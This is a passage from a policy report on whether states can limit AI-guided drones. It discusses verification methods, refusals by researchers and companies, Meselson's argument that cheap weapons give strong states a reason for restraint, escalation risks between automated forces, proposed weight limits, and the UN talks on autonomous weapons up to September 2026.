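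This rating fits FPV drones better than long-range attack drones. A Shahed has few plausible civilian uses. It resembles a cruise missile, which Vaynman and Volpe rate as easy to distinguish from civilian technology. The INF Treaty, which ended in 2019, banned ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the Shahed's range of about 2,000 kilometres is well within that band. A limit on long-range drones may therefore be much easier to check than a limit on small ones, though it would cover drones with or without AI guidance.

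AI isn't one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out guidance packages, along with components such as computer chips, because they can't be weapons by themselves. They add that most of the excluded technologies would have fallen in the dead zone, which would have made the theory look stronger than it is because states had little reason to limit them anyway.

In their conclusion, they predict that military AI will look like civilian AI unless inspectors can read its code, and that states will refuse to allow this because the code would reveal too much about other systems. They therefore consider the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". This seems right for AI in general but too sweeping for some weapons. The code that makes a drone wait for approval might reveal little else if engineers kept it separate from the rest.

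### Withholding materials

Export controls can slow particular countries down, but they won't restrain everyone unless China, the main supplier, also limits itself.

Governments could avoid having to tell civilian drones from military ones by banning both. Coe and Vaynman discuss this idea for the 1920s, when a ban on all motor vehicles would have made secret tanks easier to spot but required a far greater sacrifice than anyone was willing to make. A ban on all small drones would be less disruptive, but farmers, surveyors and rescue services would lose a useful tool, and hobby parts would remain in circulation for years.

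Specialised parts are more promising. The thermal sensors for 90,000 night-capable drones would equal 15 percent of Europe's annual output, so a buyer might struggle to get that many unnoticed. But a state could leave the sensors out and attack by day.

### Refusals by researchers and companies

Some people who know how to build AI-guided weapons have refused to help. In April 2018 more than 50 researchers, led by Toby Walsh, announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened an AI laboratory with an arms company. KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and the researchers called off the boycott within days. The boycott took little effort and changed one university's stated policy, but there is no sign that it slowed South Korea's arms industry.

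Google's refusal that year was on a larger scale. It had been working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and in June Google said it wouldn't renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon carried on with other companies, including Palantir, and Maven grew into a much larger programme. Google removed the weapons promise in February 2025.

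In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic was already working with the US Defense Department when the two fell out over the terms. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It said current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons, though it didn't object to them in principle. In February Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

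OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within a day or so. It said its models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and presented this as a safeguard against their use in autonomous weapons. So the dispute changed the department's supplier and made the terms of such contracts a public issue, but it had little effect on terminal guidance, which uses small vision networks that many other companies can build.

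Drone sellers have had similar trouble. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian market, suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 because it didn't want its drones used in combat. Both armies kept buying them through resellers.

An engineer's refusal has the most effect when few others can do the work. Only a handful of companies can train the largest AI models, so refusals may matter there, but many people can write software that follows a truck. When Joseph Redmon gave up his work on YOLO, other people continued it. Refusals can still raise costs and delay projects, and nobody can measure how much work never started because engineers didn't want to do it. They also tend to be one-sided, because an engineer in California can resign in protest more safely than one in Tatarstan. Refusals may therefore restrain open societies more than their rivals.

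### Inspecting factories

The INF Treaty is the most encouraging precedent for inspecting small, mobile weapons, but the two sides destroyed only 2,692 missiles under it. Nine million drones is more than 3,000 times that number.

Suppose a country has 500 drone workshops and inspectors visit 50 of them at random each year. If the government hides its forbidden work in a single workshop, the inspectors have a 10 percent chance of visiting it. If it spreads the work over 10 workshops, the chance that they visit at least one is about 65 percent. They would still have to recognise the forbidden work when they saw it, but these odds suggest that a large secret programme is much harder to hide than a small one.

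An army that wants to use 90,000 drones has to train crews, store explosives and practise, and its rivals may notice. China's annual drone exercises and the Pentagon's public order tracker reveal more about those countries' plans than an inspector could learn from a single drone. Documents leaked from Alabuga exposed Russia's plan to build 6,000 Shaheds long before the factory had finished them. A limit on large arsenals might therefore rely mostly on ordinary intelligence, as the naval treaties did. Governments would learn much less from such intelligence about whether the drones were AI-guided.

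Coe and Vaynman suggest that an outside body could inspect each state and report only whether it was complying. Both sides would have to believe that the body was impartial and had no spies in it, which is harder given the history of Iraq. They also expect open societies to find agreements with each other easier, because outsiders already know so much about them, but this helps little between the United States and China.

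Technical evidence alone can't settle how much detection is enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year in each country, and the Soviets offered three. Neither number came from the science of detecting explosions. They settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Negotiators of a drone treaty would face the same argument over whether missing 1 percent of a country's drones is acceptable, and opponents could always demand a stricter standard.

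### Inspecting software

Inspectors can check whether a drone is running an approved program by computing the program's hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash matches that of the approved version, the two programs are almost certainly identical. The approved version could block any attack until a person confirms the target. Inspectors could read the code for that step, because it can be ordinary code that doesn't depend on how the neural network recognises targets.

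The result is reliable only until someone loads a different program. Secure boot could help, because a processor with this feature runs only software that has an approved digital signature. But if the army holds the signing key, it can approve any software it likes. If an international body holds the key, the army can't update its drones during a war without permission. An army with 50 types of drone that updated each of them every four weeks would need approval for 650 versions a year, which no army at war is likely to accept.

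Rules about what the neural network recognises would be harder still to check. An inspector could test a drone on thousands of pictures, but not on every view of every ambulance, and so couldn't be sure it would never attack one. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors compare physical measurements with objective standards, while methods for examining the inside of a neural network aren't yet good enough for experts to accept the results as conclusive.

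Researchers have worked more on verifying the training of very large AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six methods for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Training a small network for a drone may need only one good computer for a few days, so several of these methods would have nothing to detect. The right-hand column of the table is an inference from how each method works.

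| Method for large AI projects | Would it work for small models on drones? |
|---|---|
| Security features built into the chips | Partly, but an army could swap a cheap processor for one without them |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | No, because the training can take place on one computer |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | No, because one computer doesn't stand out |
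| Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Yes, but a small team may not include one |
| Interviews with staff | Yes, with the same weakness |
| National intelligence | Yes, and best for large programmes |

Baker and colleagues distinguish checking that declared work follows the rules from checking that there is no undeclared work. Small models make the first task easier, since an inspector could rerun a declared model on a laptop. They make the second close to hopeless, because a drone's software can fit on a memory card, which is much easier to hide than a data centre with its large building and power supply.

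Even for large models, the technical methods need much more development, and Daley warns that progress could backfire. Software that is better at spotting cheating is also better at extracting secrets from harmless data. The inspected state may then share less, which leaves more doubt and leads its rival to demand more access. He suggests designing monitoring equipment so that the inspected state can verify what the equipment collects. For drones, that might mean a device that reports only whether the hash matches.

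### Judging by use

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when a technology is in the dead zone, states should try to regulate how others behave instead of what they own. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. The drawback is that a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That is more tolerable with drones than with nuclear bombs, because a single illegal drone attack is unlikely to decide a war.

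A rule for AI-guided weapons might require a person to approve each target. The wreckage often won't show whether anyone did, as with the Kargu-2 drones in Libya, but an army could record each approval. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target before the link fails, so the ground station can save the picture, the time and the pilot's command even if the drone is destroyed.

In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed a way to make these records trustworthy. The army computes a hash of each record soon after the attack and deposits the hash with an international body. The hash reveals nothing about the attack. If someone later alleges a violation, the army hands over the record and investigators compute the hash again. If the two hashes differ, someone has changed the record.

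Depositing a hash of each attack record would expose later tampering, but an army could still fake a record beforehand or leave out an illegal attack. Investigators might catch an omission if they found wreckage from an attack with no matching record. An army could blame one or two missing records on lost files, but hundreds would be harder to explain. The records would also show where pilots were and what they could see, so armies would want to release as few as possible. A pilot who approved 50 targets in a minute would leave 50 valid records without having exercised much judgment, though investigators could see how long each decision took.

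Treaties can also work with weak verification. Besides the naval treaties, Vaynman and Volpe list machine guns and laser weapons among the technologies that states have limited without inspections. Lasers are common throughout the civilian economy, yet states agreed to ban the ones designed to blind people. It probably helped that few armies had come to depend on these weapons.

Landmines are closer to drones, since they are cheap, easy to make and easy to hide. The treaty that bans anti-personnel mines relies mainly on states to report on themselves, and its members have still destroyed tens of millions of mines. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave it. They left openly and did so because they wanted the option of using mines against a Russian attack, so better inspections would not have kept them in.

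## Could cheapness give strong states a reason for restraint?

Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty because a cheap weapon can help a smaller state hold off a larger one. A larger state might want a ban on cheap weapons for the same reason. Its military lead depends on warships, stealth aircraft and satellites that few rivals can afford, and that lead shrinks whenever cheaper weapons can do the same job.

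A strong state would most like to be the only owner of a new weapon. If it can't be, it should prefer that nobody owns the weapon rather than that everybody does. A cheap weapon is easy to copy, so the state won't remain the only owner for long. It should therefore agree to give up the weapon under a ban, provided that the ban also stops most others from having it.

In a hypothetical example, a strong state has 10 expensive warplanes and a weak one has 2, a lead of 5 to 1. Each then buys enough drones to do the work of 8 warplanes. The strong state now has the equivalent of 18 warplanes and the weak one 10, so the strong state has more firepower than before but its lead has fallen to 1.8 to 1. But if the strong state buys five times as many drones as its rival, the totals are 50 and 10, and its lead is 5 to 1 again.

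A low price hurts a rich state only when a small number of the weapons is enough to threaten what that state values most, and buying more of them doesn't protect it. This is true of a weapon that can destroy a city, but less true of FPV drones at the front in Ukraine, where both armies use as many as they can get.

Russia has already lost expensive equipment to cheap weapons. Ukraine, which has hardly any navy, has used sea drones to sink Russian warships and push most of the Black Sea Fleet out of Sevastopol. Russia responded by building more drones and did not ask for a ban. A country in the middle of a war may be a poor test, but the argument would be stronger if at least one state had reacted to such losses by seeking limits.

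The argument also applies more to some strong states than others. The United States leads in expensive weapons and struggles to make small drones without Chinese parts. China dominates the market for small drones, so it would give up more by limiting them.

### Meselson and the anthrax factory

The argument comes from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who consulted for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the summer of 1963. He visited Fort Detrick, the army's centre for biological weapons, where he saw a seven-storey building with fake windows and asked what it was for. In the Future of Life Institute's *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019), he recalled his guide saying that the army made anthrax there because biological weapons were much cheaper than nuclear ones.

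Meselson decided that the cheapness of biological weapons was a reason for the United States to stop developing them. The country already had nuclear weapons, which few others could afford. If it developed a cheap weapon that killed as many people, it would show poorer countries how to get the same power. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he compared this to inventing a hydrogen bomb that cost a dollar.

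He also thought that other countries would follow the American example. *Meselson Says US Policy Spurs Propagation* (1966), a press report, put American spending on developing chemical and biological weapons at about $200 million a year and described how he had called on the government to encourage disdain for such research. He told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, in *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969), that American policy could have a "possibly decisive effect" on whether other countries held back.

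Meselson considered his argument unanswerable, yet it changed little for six years. President Johnson's national security adviser promised to keep biological weapons out of the war plans, but the people developing them had friends in Congress, and the funding continued. When Richard Nixon became president, he chose Henry Kissinger as his national security adviser. Kissinger had worked in the building next to Meselson's at Harvard, and when the two ran into each other at Boston airport, Kissinger asked him what to do about biological weapons. Meselson offered to write him some papers.

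### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. According to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a collection of document summaries, his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review that spring. The National Security Council discussed the review's report a week before the announcement. The resulting order, the council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), began by dropping the term "chemical and biological warfare" and separating the two programmes.

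Nixon's different treatment of chemical and biological weapons suggests that low price was not his decisive reason for giving up the biological ones. Chemical weapons are cheap too, but he gave up only their first use and kept the stockpile. Meselson agreed that the United States still needed them. Soldiers who expect gas have to fight in masks and protective suits, which slow them down, so if only one side has gas, it gains an advantage.

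The argument about cheap weapons did reach Nixon, though. In an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Meselson said that the memorandum prepared for Nixon gave two main reasons for renouncing biological weapons. The United States had more reliable ways to meet its major military needs, and it couldn't persuade other countries not to acquire biological weapons while it was making its own. Meselson was recalling, many years later, a decision he had worked for.

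Jonathan Tucker, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, discussed other motives Nixon may have had in *Biological warfare*, a 2000 book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Nixon was under heavy criticism for using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and may have hoped to deflect it while keeping the option of modernising the chemical arsenal. Officials said that biological weapons were unpredictable and might cause global epidemics, but Tucker says both claims were false. In a 1964 test over the Pacific, a cloud of bacteria 32 miles long travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious, and none of the diseases in the American arsenal spread from person to person. He finds it plausible that Nixon played down the weapons to discourage poorer countries from building a "poor man's atomic bomb".

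The United States also faced diplomatic pressure. Britain had proposed a treaty, and the American ambassador to the United Nations warned Kissinger that his delegation would struggle without a settled policy. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) introduced the decisions as "major initiatives in the disarmament field". According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said privately that the country would never use germs and could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

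Nixon's decision about toxins a few months later had even less to do with price. Toxins are poisons that living things make but chemists can sometimes copy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them all, the State Department wanted to give them all up, and Kissinger recommended giving up only those that came from living things. Meselson (1970) told Kissinger in *What Policy for Toxins?* that a complete renunciation would lose "nothing of important value". Nixon gave them all up. According to Meselson, Kissinger said Nixon was persuaded by the paper's section on the president's credibility, which borrowed a newspaper's remark that it would look odd to renounce one kind of poison and keep another.

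The record therefore supports a modest version of Meselson's claim, that concern about cheap weapons was one of several reasons for a decision that required the United States to give up very little.

### The treaty and the Soviet Union

Nixon's decision helped Britain's proposal become the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons but has no inspection system. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, note that both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. The Soviet Union continued its offensive program after the United States ended its own.

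The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme in secret. An anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and officials blamed contaminated meat. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* reports that President Yeltsin later admitted the programme had run throughout the Cold War. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, wrote after defecting that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. So a strong state can give up a weapon in its own interest and still fail to convince its main rival that it has.

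A Soviet negotiator once told Meselson that a treaty can help even without inspections, because when a committee considers a secret programme, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if the other side finds out. That objection clearly didn't stop the Soviet programme.

But Meselson was worried mainly about countries that had no weapons of mass destruction, and the Soviet Union had thousands. The ban has done better with the countries he was worried about. Tucker thinks many more states would have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept its own, though nobody can check this. After the Second World War, the American government let its scientists publish papers on choosing, preparing and spraying the agents. Meselson pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that terrorists and criminals had nevertheless used them very rarely and only on a small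 scale. Cheap materials and open knowledge therefore don't always make a weapon common, although the 2015 letter assumed they would.

### Russell's version

Stuart Russell adapted Meselson's argument for a meeting of the CCW in Geneva in 2015. He doubted that moral appeals would sway governments that distrusted each other's morals, so he appealed to their self-interest. He asked the diplomats to think about where the technology was heading. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and one person could release them all at once because none would need a pilot. He concluded that such drones would become cheap, selective weapons of mass destruction.

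Russell calls this scenario speculative, but the volume and weight limits just about allow it. A 40-foot container holds around 67 cubic metres and carries about 27 tonnes. If it held a million drones, each could take up 67 cubic centimetres, a cube about 4 centimetres across, and weigh 27 grams. The three grams of explosive per drone would total only three tonnes. Research quadcopters of that weight exist, but they fly for only about seven minutes, so someone would have to open the container within a few kilometres of the victims. The drones would also have to find people with a tiny camera and computer.

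In the audience, Russell found himself popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, and unpopular with the Americans and the British. This is the opposite of what the argument implies, because if cheap weapons help weak states against strong ones, the weak states should have been the ones to object. They may have expected the Americans to get the weapons first and keep the lead for years. Russell suspected the American and British delegations of wanting to stay ahead of any enemy that developed AI weapons, so they may have expected the same.

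### How well does the analogy fit?

No American service wanted biological weapons. Meselson told the Future of Life Institute that the Air Force couldn't work out how many planes an attack would need, the Army worried about infecting its own soldiers, and the Navy wanted to keep its ships clean. The diseases also took one to several days to appear, which made the weapons useless in a battle. He judged a weapon's standing in the military by the rank of the officers who supported it, and chemical and biological weapons rarely had a supporter above colonel.

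Drones would score much higher by this measure. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, and the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare. Soldiers use drones every day and can see the results within minutes. An army that gave them up would lose far more than the United States lost through Nixon's decision.

Nixon also had a substitute for biological weapons, because nuclear weapons could deter the same enemies. Ukraine uses drones partly because it lacks enough artillery shells, and it has no other substitute for them. A rich country has more alternatives and could accept a ban more easily, but that gives poorer countries a reason to suspect its motives.

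Meselson wasn't sure that his argument would apply to autonomous weapons. He agreed with Tegmark that "they'll be so cheap" is a reason against a weapon, and that even one autonomous weapon could do harm in a terrorist's hands. But he pointed out that disease was a new way to fight, whereas autonomous weapons still shoot people or blow them up. Armies have moved from stones to bullets to drones in small steps, and it's hard to say where they should have stopped. He thought a treaty on robots might be much harder to reach, but added that he didn't know enough to have an opinion.

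The analogy fits the tiny drones that Russell described better than it fits drones in general. No army is known to depend on swarms of palm-sized weapons that hunt people, so an army that gave them up would lose only a future option. Such weapons would also be more useful for killing civilians than for stopping a tank.

### What made other bans hold?

States have banned other weapons that were cheap, with very different results.

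| Weapon | Price | Military use when states banned it | Stigma | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | low | little in battle | strong | almost no known use in war since the ban, but a huge secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical | low | moderate, but much less against troops with masks | strong | states destroyed all declared stocks by 2023; Syria used gas repeatedly |
| Anti-personnel mines | very low | high for a country with a long border to defend | strong in many countries, weak in several major powers | members destroyed tens of millions; five left in 2025–26 |
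| Blinding lasers | uncertain | little | fairly strong | hardly any known use |

Price doesn't explain the differences, since biological weapons, chemical weapons and mines are all cheap. Usefulness explains more of them. Biological weapons and blinding lasers had few military supporters. The United States cancelled its rifle-mounted laser in October 1995, the same month states agreed to ban blinding lasers.

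Chemical weapons took much longer to ban. Meselson, in *Edging Toward Chemical Arms Control*, described the 1925 Geneva Protocol as effectively a promise not to use them first, since states could still retaliate in kind. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), most countries now think its rules bind even states that never joined. A ban on possessing chemical weapons came only in 1993. By then good masks had made gas less useful against modern armies, and the chemical industry, which wanted a better public image, was helping to design the inspections. Governments have mostly used gas where it still worked, as Iraq did against poorly protected Iranian troops in the 1980s and Syria did against people who had no protection.

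Stigma matters too, but it's hard to separate from usefulness. The book that Tucker reviewed argued that armies avoided germ weapons because they were poor weapons, while Tucker thought that moral disgust had played a large part. Meselson distinguished between whether a weapon is effective and whether it helps the state that has it. Germs could kill many people, but a government caught with them today would risk sanctions or an attack. So a ban that creates a strong stigma can make a weapon less useful. Four cases are too few to measure how much each factor contributed.

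A ban can lose members when the weapon becomes more useful, as the 1997 landmine treaty has. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. Five countries have left since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the treaty on cluster munitions. Members of the mine treaty can't withdraw during a war, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations instead, although other members dispute that the treaty allows this.

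Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. Stigma may still hold back a country that feels fairly safe or has a long tradition of supporting such treaties. More than 150 countries remain members, but most of them don't expect an invasion.

The withdrawals are a bad sign for a drone ban. The countries that left wanted a cheap way to slow a Russian attack, and drones also provide one. The same governments would probably refuse a drone ban, or leave it when they felt threatened. That makes a ban less attractive to strong states too, since it would bind them but not the neighbours it was meant to restrain.

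### Machines that set each other off

Strong states also have a reason for restraint even if they keep their lead, because two automated forces could start or widen a war that neither government wanted. Russell says that a false alarm could lead to real, automated retaliation, and that military planners already take this possibility seriously.

The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer made this argument most fully in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (*Survival*, 2017). They imagined two rival swarms patrolling close to each other in a crisis. Each side programs its swarm to react quickly, because the one that shoots first may destroy the other. But both sides keep their software secret, so they can never test the swarms together. One swarm might mistake sunlight on metal for a rocket launch and open fire, and the other would shoot back before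 any officer understood what was happening.

They compared this with the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other's sales and the main American share index lost several hundred points within minutes. The index recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Exchanges now pause trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but nobody could impose such a pause on two hostile armies.

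Speed matters because a chain of responses can finish before people step in. Suppose each side answers every attack with one that is 20 percent larger. After 30 exchanges, the last attack is about 240 times the size of the first. This takes five hours if officers spend ten minutes on each decision, which is long enough for a phone call between capitals, but only half a minute if software takes one second. If each side answers with less than it received, the exchange dies out at any speed, so the rules that programmers write matter as much as the reaction time.

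Low prices increase the danger of accidental fire because states can buy more drones, and rival drones then meet more often. If they have a one in 100,000 chance of opening fire by mistake each time they meet, and they meet 10 times a day, a mistake happens about once every 27 years. If they meet 1,000 times a day, it happens about every 100 days.

Altmann and Sauer also worried about surprise attacks on nuclear forces. Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 made this worry more concrete, because it hit some bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state that fears losing such forces to drones may put them on higher alert.

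### The RAND wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame in which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, tried out some of these ideas. They set it in a future crisis in East Asia involving the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas, with autonomous weapons in wide use. Players could choose how much freedom to give their machines, and some gave them more to show resolve. When North Korea unexpectedly fired a missile, American and Japanese systems automatically responded with force, and the conflict grew in a way their players hadn't intended.

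The game shows how such an escalation could happen, but a single game can't establish how likely it is. The result also depends partly on how the designers expected the machines to behave, and the players risked nothing by handing control to the machines. Without a second game in which people controlled all the weapons, nobody can tell whether the crisis would have gone better.

The players didn't necessarily see replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a sign of weaker commitment to allies. But the researchers thought crewed forces might deter an enemy better, because an attack on them would kill people and make retaliation more likely.

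Uncrewed weapons can also make a crisis less likely to escalate, because no crew dies when one is destroyed. Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If the aircraft had carried a crew, he might well have decided differently.

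### Drones as a deterrent

Many officers think cheap autonomous weapons will prevent wars by making invasions fail. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, told *The Washington Post* that he would turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded, to give other forces a month to arrive. An invasion fleet would have to cross about 130 kilometres of open water in large ships, and drones with enough range could attack the ships from hidden launchers along the coast. Terminal guidance would be especially useful because jamming would be heavy.

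This fits Jervis's point that weapons good mainly for defence make both sides safer. Drones that can reach only the strait don't threaten Chinese cities. But the same plan needs software that acts without waiting for orders, which worries Altmann and Sauer. A commander could keep the drones in their launchers until a person confirmed that an invasion had begun. The delay would matter little because a fleet takes hours to cross the strait.

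The fear of escalation therefore supports a narrower form of restraint than Meselson's argument does. Governments could keep large numbers of AI-guided drones if a person had to approve the first shot and any retaliation. They would have a selfish reason to follow this rule even if their rivals ignored it, at least where they had time to decide. The rule is hardest to follow in defense against missiles or fast drones, because a delay of a few seconds may lead to the loss of a ship.

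### A ban by weight

In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of a ban to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. Russell reports that one idea was to ban only small autonomous weapons, with a treaty setting a minimum weight and explosive payload. This would rule out the million drones in a container but let the major powers continue with autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, so none of them would need to fear that a rival would surprise it with one of these larger weapons.

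The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 is the model for such restraint. According to Russell, an engineer in Russia had designed a bullet that burst inside its victim, and Russian diplomats feared that it would start an arms race. They called a meeting where states agreed not to use explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The limit ruled out exploding bullets, which hit one soldier, but allowed artillery shells, which armies weren't willing to give up. Russia, a strong state, had the weapon first and chose to ban it, much as Meselson's argument recommends.

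Russell says the ban still holds "at least approximately". Aircraft guns later fired explosive shells that weighed well under 400 grams, and states accepted this because the targets were other aircraft. The rule against using exploding bullets on people has lasted better than the 400-gram limit. A weight limit on drones might weaken in the same way if small autonomous drones proved useful against other drones.

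Russell doesn't propose specific limits for drones. The table shows three possible minimum payloads, assuming that every weapon listed operates autonomously. The payload listed for the Shahed is a common estimate for the basic version.

| Weapon | Explosive payload | 400 g minimum | 2 kg minimum | 25 kg minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's imagined quadcopter | 3 g | banned | banned | banned |
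| Typical FPV drone | 0.5 to 2 kg | allowed | mostly banned | banned |
| Kargu-2 | 1.4 kg | allowed | banned | banned |
| Harpy | 23 kg | allowed | allowed | banned |
| Shahed | about 50 kg | allowed | allowed | allowed |

A 400-gram minimum would be easy to accept because it would ban almost no autonomous weapons that armies now use. A 2-kilogram minimum would ban the drones that armies are buying by the million, but only if those drones chose their own targets. A drone with terminal guidance would remain legal at any weight as long as a pilot picked the target.

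Inspectors could weigh a drone much more easily than they could examine its software, but they would still have to know whether a small armed drone was autonomous. A treaty could avoid this by banning all armed drones below the limit, including piloted ones. That would be a substantial sacrifice, because soldiers in Ukraine drop grenades from small camera drones, and many of those grenades contain less than 200 grams of explosive.

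Mass attacks would still be possible under the limit. If a larger drone takes up 24 litres, about the size of an FPV drone in its box, a 40-foot container holds 2,800 of them. A million drones would fill about 360 containers and, at $500 per drone, cost $500 million. A state could afford that, but few terrorist groups could, and they would find it hard to hide so many containers. A low limit would therefore do more to prevent mass killing by small groups than by states.

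Russell considers a ban on only smaller autonomous weapons better than nothing but far from ideal. By allowing larger ones, states would in practice accept that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers competing to make cheaper and more agile weapons would keep pushing against the size limit, and a black market in the banned weapons would probably appear. He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple. The chemical weapons ban forbids even tear gas in war, although police in many countries may use it.

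Nixon's decision about toxins gives this objection some support. He could have banned toxins made by living things and allowed identical ones made in a laboratory, but soldiers would have struggled to tell which kind had poisoned them. The difference between a 3-gram charge and a 25-kilogram one is much easier to see. The toxin case counts more strongly against a limit in the middle of the range, which would ban a drone with 1.9 kilograms of explosive but allow one with 2.1 kilograms.

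A weight limit might also be unfair, because it would favor countries that can afford autonomous submarines. Ukraine, Taiwan and Iran rely on cheap weapons against richer enemies and would have little reason to accept a limit that covered their main drones. They might accept one low enough to ban only weapons that nobody uses yet, as states did with blinding lasers, but states would have to agree on it before any army came to depend on those weapons.

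## What have states agreed, and what have they refused?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. By December 2026 states had agreed on a non-binding description of these weapons and some general principles for their use, and had given themselves two more years to write an "instrument" that may or may not be binding. Around 100 governments wanted binding rules sooner. None of the main proposals would limit how many AI-guided drones a country can build.

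### Twelve years of talks

The members of the CCW agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By the convention's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, 40 countries were calling for new law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for keeping the conference from opening negotiations. An American proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct won little support, and the conference settled for ten more days of talks.

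In 2023 the members told the experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument" (UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 2025). This got around the dispute by letting the experts draft the contents of an agreement before anyone decided whether it would be a treaty. The members wanted the work done by the end of 2025 if possible (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The experts finished in September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

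Support for negotiations grew quickly late in the process. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70, 66 of them CCW members.

Sixty-six is 52 percent of the 128 members, but a single member can block a decision. If each member independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal, all 128 would accept it only about 28 percent of the time. Governments influence each other, so this isn't a forecast, but it illustrates how hard consensus is to reach even when almost everyone agrees.

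### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The experts adopted their text on 4 September 2026. The chair summarised it the following week at a preparatory meeting, which was automatically transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The text describes the weapons and affirms that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to them. It requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that attacks comply with that law. It also lists measures to reduce risks over a weapon's lifetime and to keep people accountable.

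The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, welcomed the principle that people can't transfer accountability to a machine. But it complained that the text mostly repeats general rules and offers little guidance to people who develop or use the weapons.

Earlier drafts were stricter. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. They removed requirements that the weapons behave in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that people review AI-identified targets before an attack. Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes, according to Tan (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report on the same investigation by the Chinese news agency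 Xinhua.

The requirement for people to review targets would have mattered most for drones, because it would have ruled out attacks on targets that only the software had detected. The revisions also removed traceability, meaning the ability to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack something. Without it, an army has no specific duty to keep attack records that would let investigators check who approved what. Norway regretted losing a rule that a person must authorise any major change to a weapon's mission or targets.

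The American delegation gave a milder account at the preparatory meeting, saying the group had run out of time on some subjects, such as when to repeat a weapon's legal review after someone modifies it. Repeat reviews are a difficulty for drones, since an army that updates their software every four weeks might need 13 reviews a year for each model. But lack of time is a poor explanation for why the text no longer mentions reliability and predictability, which Brazil said had been in every previous version.

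### The Seventh Review Conference

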